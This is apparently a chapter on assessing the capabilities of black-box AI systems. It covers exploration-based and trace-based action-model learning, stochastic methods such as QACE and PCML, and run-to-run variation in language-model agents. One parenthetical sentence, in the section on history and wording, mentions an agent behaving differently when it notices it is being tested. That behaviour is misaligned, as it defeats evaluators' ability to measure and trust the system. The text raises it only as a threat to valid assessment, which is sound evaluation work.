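At first the model is nearly empty and most actions are random. Later, the program can reach situations that take several deliberate steps and that a random walk would rarely find. Chitnis and colleagues prove that the learned model converges to the true one with probability one if exploration goes on forever, so an assessor can't use this result to decide when to stop.

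Verma and colleagues object that GLIB puts a much higher burden on the AI system, which has to invent goals, make plans and correct the model. This is true if the robot runs GLIB itself. But these steps need only the robot's instructions and the resulting states, so the assessor could run GLIB on her own computer and have the robot carry out only the actions.

A random goal may teach the program nothing new. OLAM (Lamanna and colleagues, 2021) looks for informative situations more directly. According to *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026), it makes multi-step plans to reach states that distinguish competing models. On this account, OLAM resembles AIA, except that it cannot set the start state. Verma and Srivastava instead describe OLAM as a method that does not focus on acquiring directed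 observations. Jewett and colleagues are probably right, since they ran OLAM in their experiments and Verma and Srivastava did not.

Jewett and colleagues developed a program called OHCAM that can also learn conditional effects and effects on objects that the instruction doesn't mention. In one of their examples, a robot wipes a plate with a sponge. If the sponge is dirty, the plate gets dirtier, and if there is a can on the plate, the wiping knocks it off.

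OHCAM doesn't discard a candidate after one wrong prediction. It gives each candidate a score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha^{\text{number of conditions}} \times \epsilon^{\text{number of wrong predictions}}$$

Both α and ε lie between 0 and 1. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the bound above.) Suppose α is 0.5 and ε is 0.1. An extra condition, such as "if the sponge is dirty", halves a candidate's score, and each wrong prediction divides it by ten, so the extra condition is worth including if it prevents even one mistake. OHCAM begins with very simple candidates and adds conditions only when they are needed to fit the data.

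OHCAM chooses actions whose outcomes the candidates disagree about. If half of them by weight predict that an action will work and half predict that it won't, observing the outcome gives one bit of information. If the split is 99 to 1, it gives only about 0.08 bits on average. OHCAM also simulates several steps ahead, because the most informative state may take several actions to reach.

Jewett and colleagues ran the test that was missing from the comparison with FAMA. They ran the same learning programs on random data, on data chosen by OHCAM, and on demonstrations by an expert planner that had access to the true model (with 20% random actions mixed in). They then measured the share of new planning problems that each program could solve with its learned model. OHCAM did far better with its own data than with random data, and within 100 actions it matched its results with expert data. Other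 programs also solved more problems when they learned from OHCAM's data than from random data. Choosing the data therefore helps in itself, regardless of which program learns from it.

The learning program matters too. In this table, OHCAM and OLAM collected their own data, and the other two programs received the expert's:

| Benchmark | OHCAM | OLAM | Conditional-SAM | Cluster&Intersect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
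| Satellite | 96% | 20% | 100% | 98% |
| Maintenance | 100% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| Briefcase | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Miconic | 100% | 0% | 82% | 100% |
| CityCar | 70% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Nurikabe | 96% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

On the larger benchmarks, 100 actions were not enough for Conditional-SAM, the safe method of Mordoch and colleagues, to drop its false conditions. OLAM's scores of zero mostly reflect the choice of benchmarks, since it can learn only plain STRIPS effects. AIA has the same limit and would probably have scored poorly too. Jewett and colleagues did not test AIA, and they measured solved problems rather than correct palm tuples, so their results don't show how much of AIA's advantage over FAMA came from its questions.

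OHCAM also tolerates errors in its observations. With 10% noise it learned no false effects, and its performance declined gradually as the noise rose to 40%, while the other programs declined sharply. Jewett and colleagues then used it on a real robot arm with about 5% noise in perception and execution. After 250 actions in each of two tasks, the learned models solved all the test problems, while models without conditional effects solved 20% in one task and 40% in the other. Tolerating noise is a practical advantage over AIA, which could discard the correct model because of one wrong label.

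The main danger of exploration is an action that the robot can't undo, such as dropping the only egg.

### Learning from a list of instructions

The least informative logs contain only the instructions the robot carried out, with no states or predicates. LOCM could already produce a model from these logs, but with no guarantee that it matched the hidden one. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (2024), by Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, introduced SIFT, an algorithm that is guaranteed to learn a model equivalent to the hidden one if the traces are rich enough. The time it takes to recover the predicates grows in proportion to the length of the traces. SIFT assumes that the hidden model is well formed, meaning that no action adds a fact that is already true or deletes one that is already false.

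This assumption makes it possible to discover predicates. Suppose the log shows drive(t1, l1, l2) followed by drive(t1, l2, l3). SIFT considers a possible predicate about a truck and a location that changes when the truck arrives and when it leaves. In a well-formed model, two successive changes to the same fact must have opposite effects. Truck t1 arrives at l2 and then leaves it, so if arriving makes the fact true, leaving makes it false. If t1 left l2 twice without arriving in between, leaving would have to make the fact true one time and false the other, and SIFT would reject the predicate. Checking these constraints is a simple logic problem that computers solve quickly. The surviving predicate behaves exactly like at(truck, location).

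But SIFT can't name the predicate. It doesn't use the user's vocabulary, so the assessor has to work out what each invented predicate means and whether the user has a word for it.

SIFT also needs the log to name every object that an action involves. When a robot unstacks a block, for example, the entry has to name both that block and the one below it. Real logs often leave out such details because the robot doesn't need them to carry out the instruction. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner, 2025) introduces SYNTH, an algorithm that finds preconditions that identify the missing objects. If the instruction is just "right", the missing objects are the square the robot occupies and the square to its right, and there is only one of each. However, SYNTH needs complete states as input.

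In May 2026, Gösgens and colleagues combined the two approaches and worked out how much a log may leave out. Their example is a robot that moves around a grid and delivers packages:

| Instructions in the log | What else the learner must observe | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| move(from, to), pick(package, square), drop(package, square) | Nothing | SIFT |
| move(to), pick(package), drop() | Nothing | SIFT+ |
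| right(), up(), pick(package), drop() | The robot's position and which squares are next to each other | SYNTH+ |
| right(), up(), pick(), drop() | As in the row above, plus any package on the robot's own square; no square may hold two packages | SYNTH+ |

In the last case, the learner never sees packages on other squares, but it can still recover the correct model, including a predicate for what the robot is holding. Each algorithm comes with a proof of the conditions under which it succeeds. The results don't cover noise, so although a predicate may be invisible or visible only nearby, whatever the learner observes has to be correct.

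This is the most encouraging recent work for an assessor whose developer won't provide a simulator, because ordinary logs may be enough. But even detailed logs have to contain the relevant variation. If the robot has only ever left blue locations, a better algorithm can't determine from the logs what it would do at a red one.

### Choosing a source

An assessor who has both logs and an adjustable simulator should use the logs first. Suppose the logs contain ten successful loadings, and 40 irrelevant facts are each true half the time, independently of the others. The probability that an irrelevant fact has the same value in all ten loadings is 1 in 512, so the logs most likely rule out all 40 as preconditions. The remaining candidates are the real preconditions and any facts that never vary, such as the colour of the locations.

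If there are three real preconditions and two constant facts, she can test all five in five runs by changing one at a time, compared with 46 runs if she started with all 45 facts. The logs also contain a state in which loading works, which can be the hardest thing to find.

| What the assessor has | What to use | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A simulator that she can set to any state | Chosen questions (AIA) | Each action needs a start state in which it works |
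| Logs and such a simulator | Safe learning from the logs, then questions about the remaining facts | The logs must show complete states |
| A robot that takes instructions but can't be reset | Exploration (GLIB or OLAM) | Actions that the robot can't undo |
| The same, with noisy sensors or conditional effects | Exploration with OHCAM | It returns the most probable model, which may be wrong |
| Logs with complete states, where failures are costly | Safe learning | The model understates what the robot can do |
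| Logs with missing states | FAMA or ARMS | The result is a draft that needs checking |
| Logs of instructions only | SIFT or SIFT+ | The invented predicates have no names |

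## Systems with random outcomes, learned policies and language models

The agent interrogation algorithm (AIA) discards a candidate model after one wrong prediction. This is safe if an action always has the same result in the same state, but a real robot sometimes drops a package it handled correctly a minute earlier. If the assessor saw the drop, AIA could discard the correct model of loading, and later successes would not restore it.

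### One action with two outcomes

PPDDL, the probabilistic version of PDDL, lets an action have several outcomes, each with its own probability. Suppose the delivery robot's grip fails one time in ten:

```
(:action load_truck
  :parameters   (?package ?truck ?location)
  :precondition (and (at ?truck ?location)
                     (at ?package ?location))
  :effect       (probabilistic
                  0.9 (and (in ?package ?truck)
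                           (not (at ?package ?location)))
                  0.1 (and)))
```

The empty `(and)` means that nothing changes, so the package stays where it was.

One failed loading doesn't refute this model, because the model predicts that 10% of attempts fail. Each further failure adds evidence against the model but doesn't rule it out. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.1% under this model and 12.5% under a rival in which loading works half the time, so they favour the rival by 125 to 1.

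The empty outcome also makes preconditions harder to find. If the truck is somewhere else, loading changes nothing either, so an assessor who sees only the states can't tell a missing precondition from bad luck. A success still shows that no precondition was missing, but she has to repeat a failed test before she can conclude much from it. With a success rate of 90%, two failures in a row would happen only 1% of the time if nothing were missing. With a success rate of 6%, which one of the systems below had, she needs 49 failures in a row to get that chance below 5%.

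### Structure first, probabilities later

A probability can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many candidate models and no algorithm can eliminate them one by one. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) avoids this problem with an algorithm, QACE, that first learns the preconditions and which outcomes are possible, then estimates how likely each outcome is.

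In the first phase, a single observation can again refute a model. If the package ends up on the floor even once, every model without that outcome is wrong. An outcome that hasn't appeared yet may still be possible, so its absence doesn't refute a model that includes it.

Their main example is a café robot with an instruction to pick up an item. The robot must be where the item is, with an empty arm and some charge. It then picks up the item with probability 0.7, loses its charge with probability 0.2, and changes nothing with probability 0.1.

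QACE's questions, called policy simulation queries, have five parts:

$$q = \langle s_I, \pi, G, \alpha, \eta \rangle$$

Here s_I is the start state, π a policy, G a condition for stopping, α the maximum number of steps, and η the number of times the robot repeats the run. A policy specifies what the robot should do in each situation it may meet. A fixed list of steps would not work, because the robot cannot carry a can to the dishwasher if it failed to pick it up. For example, a policy can have the robot pick up an item if there is one on the table and its arm is empty, go to the dishwasher if it is holding an item elsewhere, and put the item in if it is holding one at the dishwasher. The answer includes every step of every run and whether the robot reached G at least once.

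QACE chooses its questions much as AIA does, using a planning program to find a disagreement between two variants of the model. It needs a special kind of planner, because the policy must lead to a disagreement whichever outcomes occur.

QACE also improves on AIA's fixed collection of start states. Once it has learned some of the robot's instructions, it uses them to move around deliberately, giving each one only where its preconditions hold, and collects states where the other instructions might work. In the worst case, it still has to search at random for a state where an instruction works.

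In the second phase, QACE estimates the probability of each outcome by counting how often it occurred in the runs recorded in the first phase, so it needs no new queries. If the robot picked up the item in 36 of 50 attempts, QACE estimates the probability as 0.72.

### What the guarantees leave open

The first of two theorems about QACE covers the model without probabilities. If the user's vocabulary can express the robot's true model, the learned model allows exactly the transitions that are possible. The second theorem is that the estimated probabilities approach the true ones as the number of runs grows without limit.

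The first theorem also needs unlimited runs, although this condition isn't stated. In its proof, the robot repeats a policy, and any outcome that appears is added to the model. An outcome with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of not appearing in n runs, so five runs miss a 5% outcome 77% of the time. But each instruction comes up in many queries, and Verma and colleagues calculate that it gets at least 2 × |P| × η runs, where |P| is the number of predicates and η is the number of runs per query. Their largest vocabulary has 13 predicates, so five runs per query gives at least 130 runs. A 5% outcome will almost certainly appear in 130 runs, but a 1% outcome, such as a robot breaking one plate in a hundred, has a 27% chance of not appearing and may therefore be missing from the finished model.

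The second theorem requires at least one start state from which the assessor can tell the outcomes apart. Suppose an instruction sometimes switches on a warning light and sometimes does nothing. If the light is already on, the two outcomes look the same, so she has to start with it off. The proof also assumes that the runs are independent and that the odds stay the same throughout. A robot violates this assumption if its gripper wears out or it learns from its mistakes during the assessment.

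### Five test systems and one rival

QACE's test systems were a simulated café robot and four based on benchmarks from planning competitions.

| System | What is random | Predicates | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café robot | Picking up items | 5 | 4 |
| Warehouse robot | Handling can destroy a delicate box | 8 | 4 |
| Driving agent | A trip can cause a flat tyre | 4 | 2 |
| First responder | Whether a victim recovers | 13 | 10 |
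| Elevator control | Moving between elevators | 12 | 10 |

Verma and colleagues compared QACE with GLIB, which explores by setting itself random goals. Both learned from one small problem with at most seven objects and were tested on problems with twice as many. Each experiment was repeated 30 times with a four-hour limit. GLIB could not be run on the café robot because the robot's control software was incompatible.

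GLIB has two versions. The version that learns rules about particular objects eventually stopped improving in accuracy, and QACE reached the same accuracy with at most 4% as many samples. The version that learns general rules ran out of time on the more complex systems after processing only a few samples. QACE was also faster on three of the four systems. Verma and colleagues say the warehouse robot was the exception because it has only two instructions, one with a fixed result. But their appendix lists four instructions for the warehouse robot, and the description fits the driving agent, so they may have mixed up the two.

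They measured error by variational distance, the average difference between the true and the learned probability of a transition. QACE's error was close to zero on all five systems. To compare QACE with GLIB, whose models don't allow this calculation, they drew one outcome from the learned model and checked whether it matched the recorded one. Even a perfect model often fails this test. For the café robot's pick-up instruction, two independent draws match with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, so the true model would have an error of 46%. A learned model's error on this test should therefore be compared with the true model's error rather than with zero.

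QACE had an advantage in these tests because the four benchmark systems have hidden models of exactly the form it searches for. The café robot is better evidence, since its controller works with continuous positions and angles and plans arm movements while it runs.

### What precision costs

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. After n independent runs,

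$$\Pr\big(|\hat{p} - p| \geq \epsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2},$$

where p is the true probability, p̂ is the observed frequency and ε is the margin of error. To keep the risk of a larger error below δ, the assessor needs at most

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

runs, rounded up. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the numerator is about 3.69. The table also applies this to two earlier examples, the Logistics benchmark with 6 actions and the kitchen robot with 15 instructions, on the assumption that each action has one unknown probability.

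| Margin of error | One probability | Logistics | Kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 runs | 1,110 | 2,775 |
| 0.05 | 738 runs | 4,428 | 11,070 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 runs | 110,670 | 276,675 |

In both cases, learning the structure takes much less testing than estimating the probabilities. AIA took 68 questions for Logistics, and changing one fact at a time would take 615 runs for the kitchen robot. At five minutes a run, learning the kitchen robot's structure would take about 51 hours, and estimating its probabilities to within 0.05 would take about 920 hours. These structure figures are for actions with fixed results. When outcomes are random, the assessor must also repeat every test that fails.

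The number of runs needed to learn an action's structure grows with the size of the vocabulary, while the number needed to estimate a probability depends only on the precision the assessor wants. Halving the margin of error quadruples the runs for a probability. With a very large vocabulary, the structure takes more runs than the probability. For an action with 1,000 instantiated predicates, learning the structure one fact at a time takes 1,001 runs, compared with 738 for the probability.

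Hoeffding's inequality holds for any probability, so it often requires more runs than necessary. The standard normal approximation gives about 385 runs for a probability near 0.5 and 139 for one near 0.9, again to within 0.05. This may help explain how QACE got so close to the true probabilities. Its formula guarantees only 40 to 130 runs for each instruction, depending on the system, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives margins of 0.21 to 0.12. The actual number was probably higher, because the program counts instantiated predicates, which usually outnumber the predicates themselves.

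A margin of 0.05 is too wide for rare accidents. If the robot has broken nothing in 738 runs, the assessor should instead work out an upper limit on the breakage rate. She needs 299 runs without a breakage to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. Her 738 runs are therefore enough to support the 1% limit but not the 0.1% limit.

### Test tasks from a tree search

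A learned policy is a program that acquired its behaviour through training, so its developers may not know under which conditions it works. An agent built around a language model doesn't have a fixed list of instructions. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) introduces PCML, an algorithm for both kinds of system. The assessor gives the system a goal in the user's vocabulary, such as clean(l1), and the system decides how to pursue it. The model that PCML learns describes the result of the whole attempt, including any mistakes in the system's planning.

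The conditions in a PCML model can contain "or", so it can describe a robot that needs a ramp or a forklift. In the paper's own example, a cleaning robot must have the vacuum cleaner and must be either charged or at its charger. It then has three possible outcomes:

- With probability 0.5, it cleans the place and runs out of charge.
- With probability 0.25, it cleans the place and ends up at the charger.
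- With probability 0.25, it runs out of charge without cleaning.

PCML works as follows:

1. Take random actions in the simulator and note which facts change. Each change becomes a goal that the system might be able to achieve.
2. For each goal, group the start states according to the outcomes seen from them.
3. Build a pessimistic model, which makes predictions only for states already tried, and an optimistic one, which extends each group to every state not seen in another group.
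4. Search for a policy for which the two models predict very different results.
5. Have the system carry out the policy 25 times, and update both models.
6. Repeat from step 4 until time runs out or 20 queries in a row bring nothing new. Return the pessimistic model.

Suppose the robot has cleaned the kitchen with the lights on. The pessimistic model makes no prediction about cleaning in the dark, while the optimistic model predicts that the robot would succeed then too, so PCML looks for a way to have the robot try it.

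Step 4 uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from programs that play board games. Each branch of the tree is a sequence of goals to give the system. The search follows a branch, uses both models to predict where it leads, and rewards the branch if the predictions differ. To decide which goal c to try next in state s, it picks the one with the highest score:

$$Q(s,c) + \kappa\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,c)}}$$

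Q is the current estimate of the reward for trying this goal and then continuing in the best way found so far. N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s,c) is the number of times the search tried this goal there, and κ is √2. Suppose the search has visited a state 100 times. The estimate for cleaning is 0.5 after 60 tries, and the estimate for fetching a key is 0.3 after 5 tries. The scores are 0.89 for cleaning and 1.66 for the key, so the search tries the key next, despite its lower estimate, because an estimate based on five tries is not very reliable. The search makes 1,000 such passes for each query, all on the assessor's computer, so they add no work for the system.

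The search has two versions. PCML-E tracks the full probability distribution that each model predicts. PCML-S follows individual sampled states and stops when it reaches a state that is possible under only one of the models, because observing the system in that state would rule out the other.

PCML requires slightly less of the simulator than AIA does. The simulator must be able to return to states it has already visited, but the assessor doesn't need to set up arbitrary states.

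Bramblett and colleagues prove that the learned probabilities converge to the true ones with unlimited samples, but their construction has a gap because it groups states that have the same possible outcomes and estimates one set of probabilities for each group. For example, a robot might lift light crates 95% of the time and heavy ones 10% of the time. Both kinds of crate go into one group because success and failure are possible for each, and after equally many tests of each the model would predict success about half the time. An assessor can avoid this by keeping separate counts for each state, but then each state needs enough runs.

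### What PCML found

Three of the agents that Bramblett and colleagues tested use language models:

- GPT-4.1-mini moves through a small grid world called MiniGrid, with locked doors, a key and lava.
- Llama-3.1-8B chooses skills for SayCan, a simulated robot arm that handles four blocks and a cup.
- Phi-4, a vision-language model, stacks blocks that it sees in a picture.

They also tested a policy trained by trial and error in the kitchen game Overcooked, and a conventional planner called LAO\* on several benchmarks.

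The learned models revealed some odd behaviour. The MiniGrid agent reached the north-west quarter of the grid in only 10% of attempts, and along the way it picked up a key and opened a door that it didn't need. It fetched the blue key from the south-west quarter 80% of the time when it started in the north-west, but failed when it started near the key. The robot arm put the green block on the yellow one in about 6% of attempts and picked up the whole tower in 40%. The systems tested are small models, and newer ones would probably do better. But a user who knew only that the agent "can fetch keys" would be unlikely to guess that it fails when it starts near the key.

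The comparison was with random exploration, which gave the system random sequences of 30 goals.

| System | Result compared with random exploration |
|---|---|
| MiniGrid | About 60% lower error (PCML-S) |
| Overcooked | About 60% lower error (PCML-E) |
| SayCan | About 20% lower error (PCML-S) |
| Blocksworld (LAO\*) | Random exploration needed 19 times as many attempts for the same error |

These figures show that choosing the test tasks helps, but they don't show how accurate the models are, because an error can be 60% lower and still be large. Before measuring the error, Bramblett and colleagues also removed the rules under which a goal was never achieved, so the figures give little information about how well the models predict failure. They did not compare PCML with QACE or GLIB.

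PCML needed a lot of computing time, with limits of 3 hours for Overcooked, 12 hours for MiniGrid and two days for the other systems. One query can contain up to 20 goals and runs 25 times, so it can require up to 500 attempts, each of which may take many steps. Even so, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error as wide as 0.27 for 25 runs, and a goal with a 6% success rate has a 21% chance of never being reached in them. Bramblett and colleagues designed PCML to look for new transitions rather than to repeat known ones, so the assessor would need extra runs for any probability that matters to her.

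Some outcomes looked random because the vocabulary left out relevant details. The robot arm's vision system often mistook the yellow block for the green one when they were close together. A predicate for "close together" might have turned much of that 6% into a rule about when stacking works. In MiniGrid, the vocabulary recorded only which quarter of the grid the agent was in, so an 80% success rate could mean that the agent always succeeds from four squares out of five. An assessor should check whether the successes and failures started from visibly different situations before using 738 runs to estimate a probability.

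The finding that adds the most work for an assessor is that the models did not generalize. Bramblett and colleagues first tried to write the models with slots for objects, as in load_truck, but these predicted poorly. For example, the MiniGrid agent could pick up the key from some quarters of the grid and not from others, even though the quarters were connected in the same way. Without AIA's assumption that all packages behave alike, an assessor would have to test the goals about each object separately, and the example with 5 trucks, 10 packages and 20 locations has 350 facts.

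### Models that an agent builds for itself

Shindo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes*, use questions for a different purpose. Their "explicit symbolic behavioral model" is the agent itself, not a description of an outside black box. It consists of readable predicates and rules for choosing actions in a video game, and a memory of how the game works. The rules are readable because the program wrote them that way.

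After each game, one part of the program writes questions about what went wrong, such as which objects are dangerous or what would have happened after a different move. It also creates probes, which save the state of the game, run a short series of actions from there, and compare the result with what the memory predicts. A language model then suggests small changes to the rules or the memory. By default, the program accepts a change if it improves the score, the answers or the predictions without making any of them much worse.

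In three Atari-style games, the resulting agents scored higher than all the alternatives tested. They were much better at answering questions than at predicting:

| Game | Answers correct and supported by evidence | Changes predicted correctly after altered actions | Same predictions by a decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 95% | 61% | 21% |
| Seaquest | 73% | 55% | 17% |
| King Kong | 86% | 38% | 14% |

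The gap between the first two columns matters to an assessor because a system can give well-supported answers about its world and still be wrong about what follows from an unusual action. The assessor's own plan-outcome queries resemble Shindo and colleagues' probes and share a weakness they list, which is that the program must be able to save and restore the state reliably.

Asking a language model what it can do cannot replace such tests. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan et al., 2025) found that the agents of the time lacked awareness of their own capabilities, which held them back.

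### The same agent, twice

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always take the most probable word. But small numerical effects in the computation still produce different outputs, according to the studies collected in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026), and repeated runs of the same agent can diverge early on. The assessor therefore still needs more than one run per question at temperature zero.

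The effect is small for averages and larger for single tasks. In *MemCode* (2026), a memory system for agents answered the same 1,540 questions six times at temperature zero, and the total number of correct answers varied by 13. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) compared three runs task by task. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93% of the tasks had the same outcome in all three runs, while the figure was 78% to 79% for DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o. An action model makes predictions about single tasks, so a stable average does little to help the assessor.

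Outcomes vary more on longer tasks. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests the entertainment systems in cars. The agent ran each of six scenarios five times. Scenarios with one to three steps always ended the same way, while those with more than seven were unstable. The agent rarely contradicted itself, and most of the variation came from runs that stopped before reaching a verdict. If each step goes the same way 95% of the time, all the steps in a three-step task will do so 86% of the time, compared with 70% for seven steps and 36% for twenty. This is a good reason to prefer AIA's questions of at most three steps to long test tasks.

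Some variation between runs doesn't matter to an assessor. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents 19 tasks with ten simulated tools that always respond the same way. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) summarizes the results. Averaged over six models, the order of the tools had a similarity of about 0.87 between runs, and the details of the instructions had a consistency of about 0.69. Correct results were associated with a stable order but not with stable details. An agent can phrase a search differently in two runs and find the same thing. PCML already ignores such differences because it records only the states at the beginning and end of an attempt.

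A developer can also restrict the agent with a harness, a program that fixes the order of the steps and checks each instruction before it takes effect. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* cites a trial in which these restrictions did not reduce accuracy over about five to ten runs of one workflow. A restricted agent should be easier to model, but the model is valid only while the customer uses the same harness.

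Repeated runs take time and money. The data-processing agent in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* called a language model roughly 4 to 7 times per task. At that rate, estimating a single probability from 738 runs takes about 3,000 to 5,200 calls.

### History and wording

PCML assumes that a system's response depends only on the state of its environment and the goal. An agent with a memory doesn't fit this assumption. Suppose the agent noted last week that truck t1 was being repaired. The truck is now back, but the agent refuses to load it, while a copy of the agent without that note would load it. The two situations have the same description in the user's vocabulary but different answers, as with the full and empty fuel tanks.

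This is a realistic worry. *STALE* (2026) tested whether agents can tell when something in their memory is no longer valid. In a repeated check on a small sample, every model stayed well below 60% overall.

The assessor could clear the memory before every run. That makes the runs independent, as the theorems and Hoeffding's inequality require, but the finished model then describes only a new agent, and the customer may have been using hers for a year. If the memory consists of readable notes, the assessor can treat it as part of the state and add a predicate such as believes_in_repair(truck). She can then test the agent with the note and without it. If she leaves the memory running instead, the agent may learn from the first runs, and the 738 repetitions no longer measure a single fixed probability. (An agent that behaves differently when it notices a test causes the same problem.)

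A language-model agent receives its goal as text, so it may respond differently to "Load p1 into t1" and "Put p1 in t1", which are the same goal in an action model. Bramblett and colleagues report no test with reworded goals, so strictly speaking, their models describe each agent together with its prompt.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points to metamorphic testing, a software testing technique that checks a relation between results instead of one exact output. Here the relation would be that two wordings of a goal succeed equally often. Checking this with a margin of 0.05 for each wording takes 1,476 runs in total. If the assessor needs only an overall success rate, she can draw a wording at random for each run, and 738 runs are enough. That rate is an average over her list of wordings, so it could hide one that always fails. The paper adds that no comprehensive framework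 yet handles variation in prompts, models, tools, memory and environments together.

### Resets and open-ended instructions

All the methods in this section that choose their questions need to start again from a known state. With a language-model agent, the assessor can restore the conversation by submitting the same text again, but may not be able to undo what the agent did outside it, such as sending an email or making a payment. Simulated tools such as those in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* solve this problem for testing, as long as they respond as the real ones would. Nobody can build a complete set of simulated tools for an agent that browses the open web.

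The list of instructions is a bigger problem, because AIA and QACE go through it one instruction at a time and a language-model agent accepts any sentence. PCML replaces the sentences with goals in the user's vocabulary. This makes the list finite, but 20 propositions still allow about 3.5 billion goals, as many as there are possible lists of preconditions. Bramblett and colleagues therefore used only goals with a single fact, of which there are at most 40. An assessor who does the same learns whether the agent can clean the kitchen and whether it can keep the door closed, but not whether it can do both at once.

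PCML also tries only goals it has derived from changes it has seen. If no cabinet opened in any of its runs, opening cabinets won't appear in the model, and a user could wrongly conclude, as with the safe models, that the agent can't open them.

More testing can't completely close this gap. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* proves that black-box tests can't, in general, establish that a system follows a rule in every case, even if the system is no more complicated than a logic circuit of limited size. AIA avoids this result only by assuming that each action has a plain list of preconditions, and the MiniGrid agent shows that this assumption is unsafe for a language model. Average performance is easier to certify, and the same paper works out when a limited number of tests can do so across several environments at once, provided that the environments overlap enough. An assessor of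 a language-model agent can therefore hope to support a claim such as "it loads the package in at least 90% of ordinary situations", but not "it always loads the package when the truck is there".

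## Describing capabilities so that users understand them

A correct action model can still be useless to the person who asked for it. Suppose a program plays a video game by pressing five keys. An assessor can describe exactly what each key does, but a user who reads the description won't learn whether the program can defeat a monster, because that depends on how the program chooses which keys to press.

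*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) separates a system's actions from its capabilities. An action is a primitive command, such as pressing a key. A capability is something the system can achieve, such as defeating a monster, using those commands and its own way of planning. Two programs with the same five keys can have different capabilities, and a software update can change a program's capabilities without changing the keys.

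Verma and colleagues' algorithm finds a system's capabilities and describes each by its preconditions and effects. They call it iCaML (interactive Capability Model Learning) in the version they published in 2022. It predates PCML, the algorithm for language-model agents and learned policies, and is simpler because it assumes that every action has a fixed result.

### A game with five keys

The main example is a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*. A hero called Link walks around a grid with walls. To win, he has to defeat a monster called Ganon and pick up a key, in either order, and then go through a door. Ganon never moves, and Link loses if he walks into Ganon's square.

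Describing what each key does doesn't help a user much. W, for example, moves Link up one square if he is facing up and nothing blocks him. If he is facing another way, W turns him to face up without moving him. A, S and D do the same for the other directions, and E picks up the key or attacks Ganon. A user could understand all five keys and still have to work out a route of a dozen key presses to see how Link might reach Ganon. Even then she would know only that a route exists, not whether the program is good enough at planning to find it.

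The user's vocabulary has seven predicates. They cover where an object is, whether a square is a wall or is clear, whether Link has the key, whether Ganon is alive, whether Link is next to Ganon, the key or the door, and whether he has escaped. As in Marpally's version of the game, no predicate covers the direction Link is facing.

### From recordings to candidate capabilities

The algorithm works as follows:

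1. Give the program random tasks, each with a start state and a goal state, and record the states it passes through.
2. Translate each state into the user's predicates.
3. Where several states in a row have the same translation, keep only one.
4. Treat each remaining change as a candidate capability.
5. Replace the particular objects with slots, and merge candidates that then have the same form.
6. Complete the preconditions and effects by asking the program questions.

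Suppose Link starts in square c1, facing right. Square c2 is above c1, and Ganon is in c3, to the right of c2. The program presses four keys:

| Key | What happens in the game | What changes in the user's words |
|---|---|---|
| W | Link turns to face up | Nothing |
| W | Link moves up | Link is at c2 instead of c1, and is next to Ganon |
| D | Link turns to face right | Nothing |
| E | Link attacks | Ganon is dead, c3 is clear, and Link is no longer next to Ganon |

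The recording has five states, but only three of them differ when described in the user's words. These three states give two candidate capabilities, which we could call "go next to Ganon" and "defeat Ganon".

The algorithm can fill in part of each description before the program answers any questions. Whatever changed must be an effect. The state just before the change also rules out one mode for every fact, as in AIA's repair step, so each precondition has at most two possible modes left. Verma and colleagues took this shortcut from Stern and Juba's method for learning from recordings.

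In step 5, the algorithm numbers the objects in the order they appear in the description. Ganon might become object 1, Link object 2, and their squares objects 3 and 4. If Link later kills Ganon somewhere else on the grid, the numbered description is the same, so the algorithm merges the two events into one capability.

The list can still become long, because every step Link takes to another square changes a fact about his position and so counts as a candidate. The implementation lets the user name the properties she cares about, such as Ganon being dead or Link having the key.

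### Asking the program to pass through chosen states

For step 6, the algorithm uses AIA to find a sequence of capabilities that distinguishes two candidate descriptions. But it can't tell the program to "defeat Ganon", because the program works only with keys and game states. It can't supply a fixed list of keys either, since the right keys depend on where Link is standing.

The algorithm instead works out which state should follow each capability in the sequence, and turns these states into full states of the game, called waypoints. It then asks whether the program can get from each waypoint to the next. The program answers yes or no, and may press any number of keys on the way.

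For example, the algorithm may need to determine whether Ganon must be alive or dead before an action. In the first waypoint, Link is next to a living Ganon. The second is the same except that Ganon is gone. The program gets from the first to the second, so the algorithm discards the description that requires Ganon to be dead beforehand.

Letting the program press any number of keys creates a problem that the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose the algorithm tests whether Link has to be next to Ganon to kill him. In the first waypoint, Link is on the other side of the grid. In the second, he is in the same place and Ganon is dead. A competent program could walk over, kill Ganon, walk back and answer yes, and the algorithm would conclude that Link doesn't have to be next to him. But the published description includes this condition, so either the algorithm never used such a question or the implementation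 limits detours.

In English, the finished description of "defeat Ganon" amounts to this:

| The player can do this when | Afterwards |
|---|---|
| The monster is alive | The monster is dead |
| The player is in one square and the monster in another | The monster has gone, and its square is empty |
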